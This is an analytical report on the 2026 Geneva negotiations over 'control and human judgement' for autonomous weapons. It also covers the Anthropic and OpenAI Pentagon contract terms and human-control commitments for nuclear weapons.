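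Reversing the order mattered because "human" now describes only the judgement. Israel welcomed the change, saying that the old phrase could easily be read as requiring continuing human control while the weapon operates. In Israel's view, people can exercise judgement through the weapon's design, its operating limits, the mission plan and the decision to activate it. Greece preferred the old order but accepted the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement delivered on 1 September, had urged states to attach "human" to both "judgement" and "control".

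When in den Bosch presented the adopted report a week later, he said this part requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law that applies in armed conflict, specifies how people exercise them, and contains measures to support them. Italy's delegate added that people can exercise control and judgement directly or indirectly.

Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that the chair had earlier asked delegations whether people could exercise judgement and control before a system selects and engages its target. The word "indirectly" in the agreed text largely settles that question. People apparently can, so nobody has to approve each target. Bangladesh had warned that "indirectly" might reduce human involvement to something remote or procedural.

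### The measures behind the phrase

The draft under discussion at the start of that week contained four main measures for putting human judgement and control into practice. They best show what the states were negotiating, though the agreed text is weaker.

- A responsible chain of command oversees the weapon, so that a person can assess whether its use would be lawful and ethical. Armenia was pleased to find a human chain of command still in the draft of 3 September.
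- People restrict the operation's scale, types of target, duration, area and number of engagements. The chair's revision dropped the number of engagements. The ICRC, Portugal, Ireland and Egypt wanted it back, and the ICRC argued that it would give users concrete guidance on what "scale" means.
- Only a person can change the weapon's targets or the parameters of its mission. Turkey stated before adoption that this would still permit autonomous functions within parameters a person had already authorised, including navigation and self-protection. After adoption, France listed limits on a system changing its own mission parameters among the points missing from the report.
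- People are able to deactivate or neutralise the weapon. Singapore objected to a related proposal, that people should keep the capacity to act on their judgement throughout the operation. It said nobody could intervene meaningfully in air defence when threats arrive within seconds.

The third measure would matter most for a weapon with no communications link. Suppose its commander limits it to one road for an hour, and the targets drive off the road. If only a person can extend the area, the weapon has to let the targets go, but if the software can extend it, the commander's judgement at launch no longer covers what the weapon does. Turkey's reading is reasonable for steering around a storm, but "self-protection" could include firing at a soldier who shoots at the drone, whom the commander may never have considered as a target.

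States also disagreed about whether the measures were obligations. The ICRC argued that all of them applied to every autonomous weapon and only the details varied. It called them a minimum because the draft set no maximum area or duration, and some measures required only that users be able to do something. Canada replied that the measures should depend on context and were neither existing obligations nor cumulative ones. On Canada's view, a commander with a good communications link might reasonably accept a longer mission. That makes sense as military planning, but it means an inspector could not find a violation solely because one measure was missing.

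Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States in particular for other cuts to the final version (*UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing*, 2026). The text no longer mentions weapons' design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability, and it covers only the law of war instead of all international law. Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute, and Panama regretted the loss of practical guidance on applying human judgement and control.

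Dropping the ethical considerations narrows the text's answer to the third question, because the reason for human involvement is now compliance with the law. The text offers little support for the view that a person must weigh each life even when an attack is lawful.

The loss of the four technical terms is harder to assess. The ICRC (2026) had argued that they helped implement the ban on weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit. According to in den Bosch, however, the agreed measures for reducing risk still rest on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances. A commander could hardly meet that requirement with an unpredictable weapon. But "can be understood" does not specify who must understand these things, or how well, and France said that experts still had to work out the technical details of testing.

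One deleted paragraph concerned weapons that nobody could use lawfully. The December 2025 draft would have had states refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring them, except for the few needed for training and developing countermeasures. The chair explained on 3 September that some delegations could not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken existing duties (UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026, second transcript). He removed the paragraph and left the subject for possible future negotiations.

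States will mostly check their own compliance. Turkey stated for the record that it would conduct legal reviews according to its own obligations, and that nothing in the report requires anyone to share source code or training data. India and the United States suggested that governments exchange information about their practice, and the United States said these exchanges should be voluntary. They might show how careful militaries set limits before a launch, but they are unlikely to expose a military that does not set them.

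### Whether "control and human judgement" is new law

Turkey most clearly denies that the phrase creates any new legal standard. Other states made related points about the text's status, though not all of them adopted Turkey's position. Portugal said that the group was neither codifying nor developing international law, France reminded delegates that they were not writing a treaty, and Panama said that the elements were not binding. The United States had argued in 2025 and 2026 that existing law does not require a fixed standard of human control.

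In an earlier draft, by contrast, the chair moved the phrase about human judgement and control from the section on existing law to the one on obligations specific to autonomous weapons, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. This suggests that at that point he thought the phrase added something to existing law, if only detail.

Like Turkey, the ICRC denies that the idea is new, but it draws nearly the opposite conclusion. It told the September meeting that existing law requires people to control a weapon's *effects* in each attack, because users have to be able to anticipate, direct and limit what their weapons do. In its view, the law does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself. If the ICRC is right, states already have to control these effects, whatever happens in Geneva. Turkey's statement, by contrast, was meant to ensure that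 joining the consensus would add nothing to its obligations.

Both sides can accept the sentence "this creates no new standard" because they disagree about what the existing standard is. A non-binding text cannot resolve that disagreement, but it may influence it. Military lawyers can now cite a phrase that 128 states accepted, and a government that claims an autonomous weapon is under human control during a month-long patrol will at least have to explain how.

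### Two more years

Campaigners wanted the CCW's Review Conference, held every five years, to turn the agreed elements into a treaty. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint appeal with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol. By September, 76 states supported negotiations on binding rules. Seventy of them belonged to the convention, more than half its members. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and New Zealand, formally proposed starting the negotiations, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026).

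The CCW decides by consensus, so a majority was not enough. When the conference ended early on 21 November 2026, it had given the expert group two more years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal force. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that a binding protocol remains possible. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference settled on "develop" because some delegations had objected to "negotiate", and names Russia and the United States as opponents of binding rules.

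Russia told the preparatory meeting that it wanted the expert group to remain a forum for discussion and saw no need for new restrictions. The United States wanted more work on how existing law applies, with more meeting time and subgroups for legal and technical questions. It said the review of modified weapons was one subject still unfinished. China asked only for a mandate that everyone could accept.

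The outcome disappointed nearly all supporters of a treaty. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had urged states to conclude one by the end of 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, still called the new mandate a significant achievement. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and pointed to the 163 states that had backed a UN General Assembly committee's call in October to negotiate an instrument. That number is much larger than 76 partly because a government can vote for negotiations in New York without committing itself to binding rules in Geneva. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down", and its director warned in Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) that delay puts civilians at risk.

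States that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as they did with anti-personnel mines. They would not need Russian or American agreement, but neither country would probably join the treaty. South Africa, which wants negotiations, warned against splitting the work among several forums. Panama doubted the value of another round of discussion without a negotiating mandate, and proposed cutting the meetings to five days if the conference could agree on nothing more.

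Making the rules legally binding would not by itself make the human role more specific. If the 2028 instrument is a binding protocol but still allows people to exercise control "indirectly", without specifying how recent or detailed their information must be, a commander could comply with it in much the same way as with the September text. Campaigners therefore need better wording as well as a treaty, and for the next two years any state can block wording it dislikes.

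### What Anthropic refused and OpenAI accepted

A supplier can impose limits faster than 128 governments can, if its customer accepts them. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Anthropic's model Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

Dario Amodei wrote that current AI was too unreliable for such weapons and could not be trusted to exercise the judgement of trained soldiers. He offered to work with the Pentagon on making AI more reliable, but said the Pentagon had not accepted. He did not object to partially autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine, and the refusal did not cover decision support, such as Claude's work with Maven.

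The Pentagon replied that it did not want to use AI for autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement either. It objected to a private company dictating how the military makes operational decisions. Both sides could therefore say that they wanted humans involved, but they disagreed about who would decide what that meant.

Both sides had a point. Elected governments, unlike suppliers, answer to voters for how they fight. If every contractor wrote its own rules of engagement, a commander might discover during an operation that her software would not work. But a manufacturer often knows better than its customer where a product fails, and refusing to supply it is the most effective warning the manufacturer can give. If it sold the product for a use it considered unsafe, it would share the blame for the deaths that followed.

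President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued in March 2026. Later that month a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation while it considered the case. Both rulings were interim and concerned whether the government could treat a supplier this way, not what a person must decide before a weapon fires.

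OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon at about the time Anthropic's talks collapsed. The contract's clause on autonomous weapons applies only where law, regulation or department policy "requires human control". Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate human *judgement*, and within weeks of the agreement American diplomats in Geneva were rejecting the term "human control", arguing that existing law does not require it. Taken literally, the clause might therefore prohibit very little. A Pentagon lawyer could treat the directive's requirement as a form of human control, but OpenAI would have trouble insisting on that reading.

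OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood when the two sides signed it, so a later change would not loosen the terms. This protection is useful while the Pentagon is updating its directive, but it also preserves the flexibility of the 2023 version.

OpenAI's decision to keep its models in the cloud is easier to verify than either company's wording, because OpenAI runs the models and can tell whether it has installed one on a drone. A weapon that has lost its link could not consult a cloud model, but a military could still use one to choose the targets before launch.

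Anthropic's terms are clearer than OpenAI's on the first question because they rule out automating both target selection and attack, but neither company's terms specify which officer must make the decision. Suppliers have a limited view of classified operations, so both companies would depend heavily on the Pentagon to know whether it was complying.

### Nuclear weapons

Governments have found it easier to promise human control over nuclear weapons. In 2022 Britain, France and the United States committed to keeping humans in control of, and involved in, all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions to use them. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The following month the US Congress made it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's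 decision on using nuclear weapons requires positive human action.

The decision these commitments cover is clearer than in most rules on conventional weapons. Governments also gave up little by making them, because no leader is eager to hand that decision to a machine. But Scharre has pointed out that governments have not specified what human control means here, and the three texts differ in what they cover.

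Stanislav Petrov's job in 1983 was to inform his superiors, so replacing him with software would conflict with the 2022 commitment if his work counted as critical. The Biden–Xi statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Under it, a government could automate its entire warning system, give its leader an assessment that an attack is 99 percent certain, and allow five minutes for a response. The leader would still decide but, like a reviewer who sees only what the software has assembled, would have no practical way to question the assessment.

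A more specific commitment could require an officer to compare warnings from two independent kinds of sensor before an alarm reaches the leader, and require a person to act before any launch order goes out. Governments could adopt both requirements without agreeing on a definition of human control. Confirming that a rival had adopted them would be much harder, because inspectors would need access to its nuclear command system, which any nuclear power would be extremely reluctant to give.
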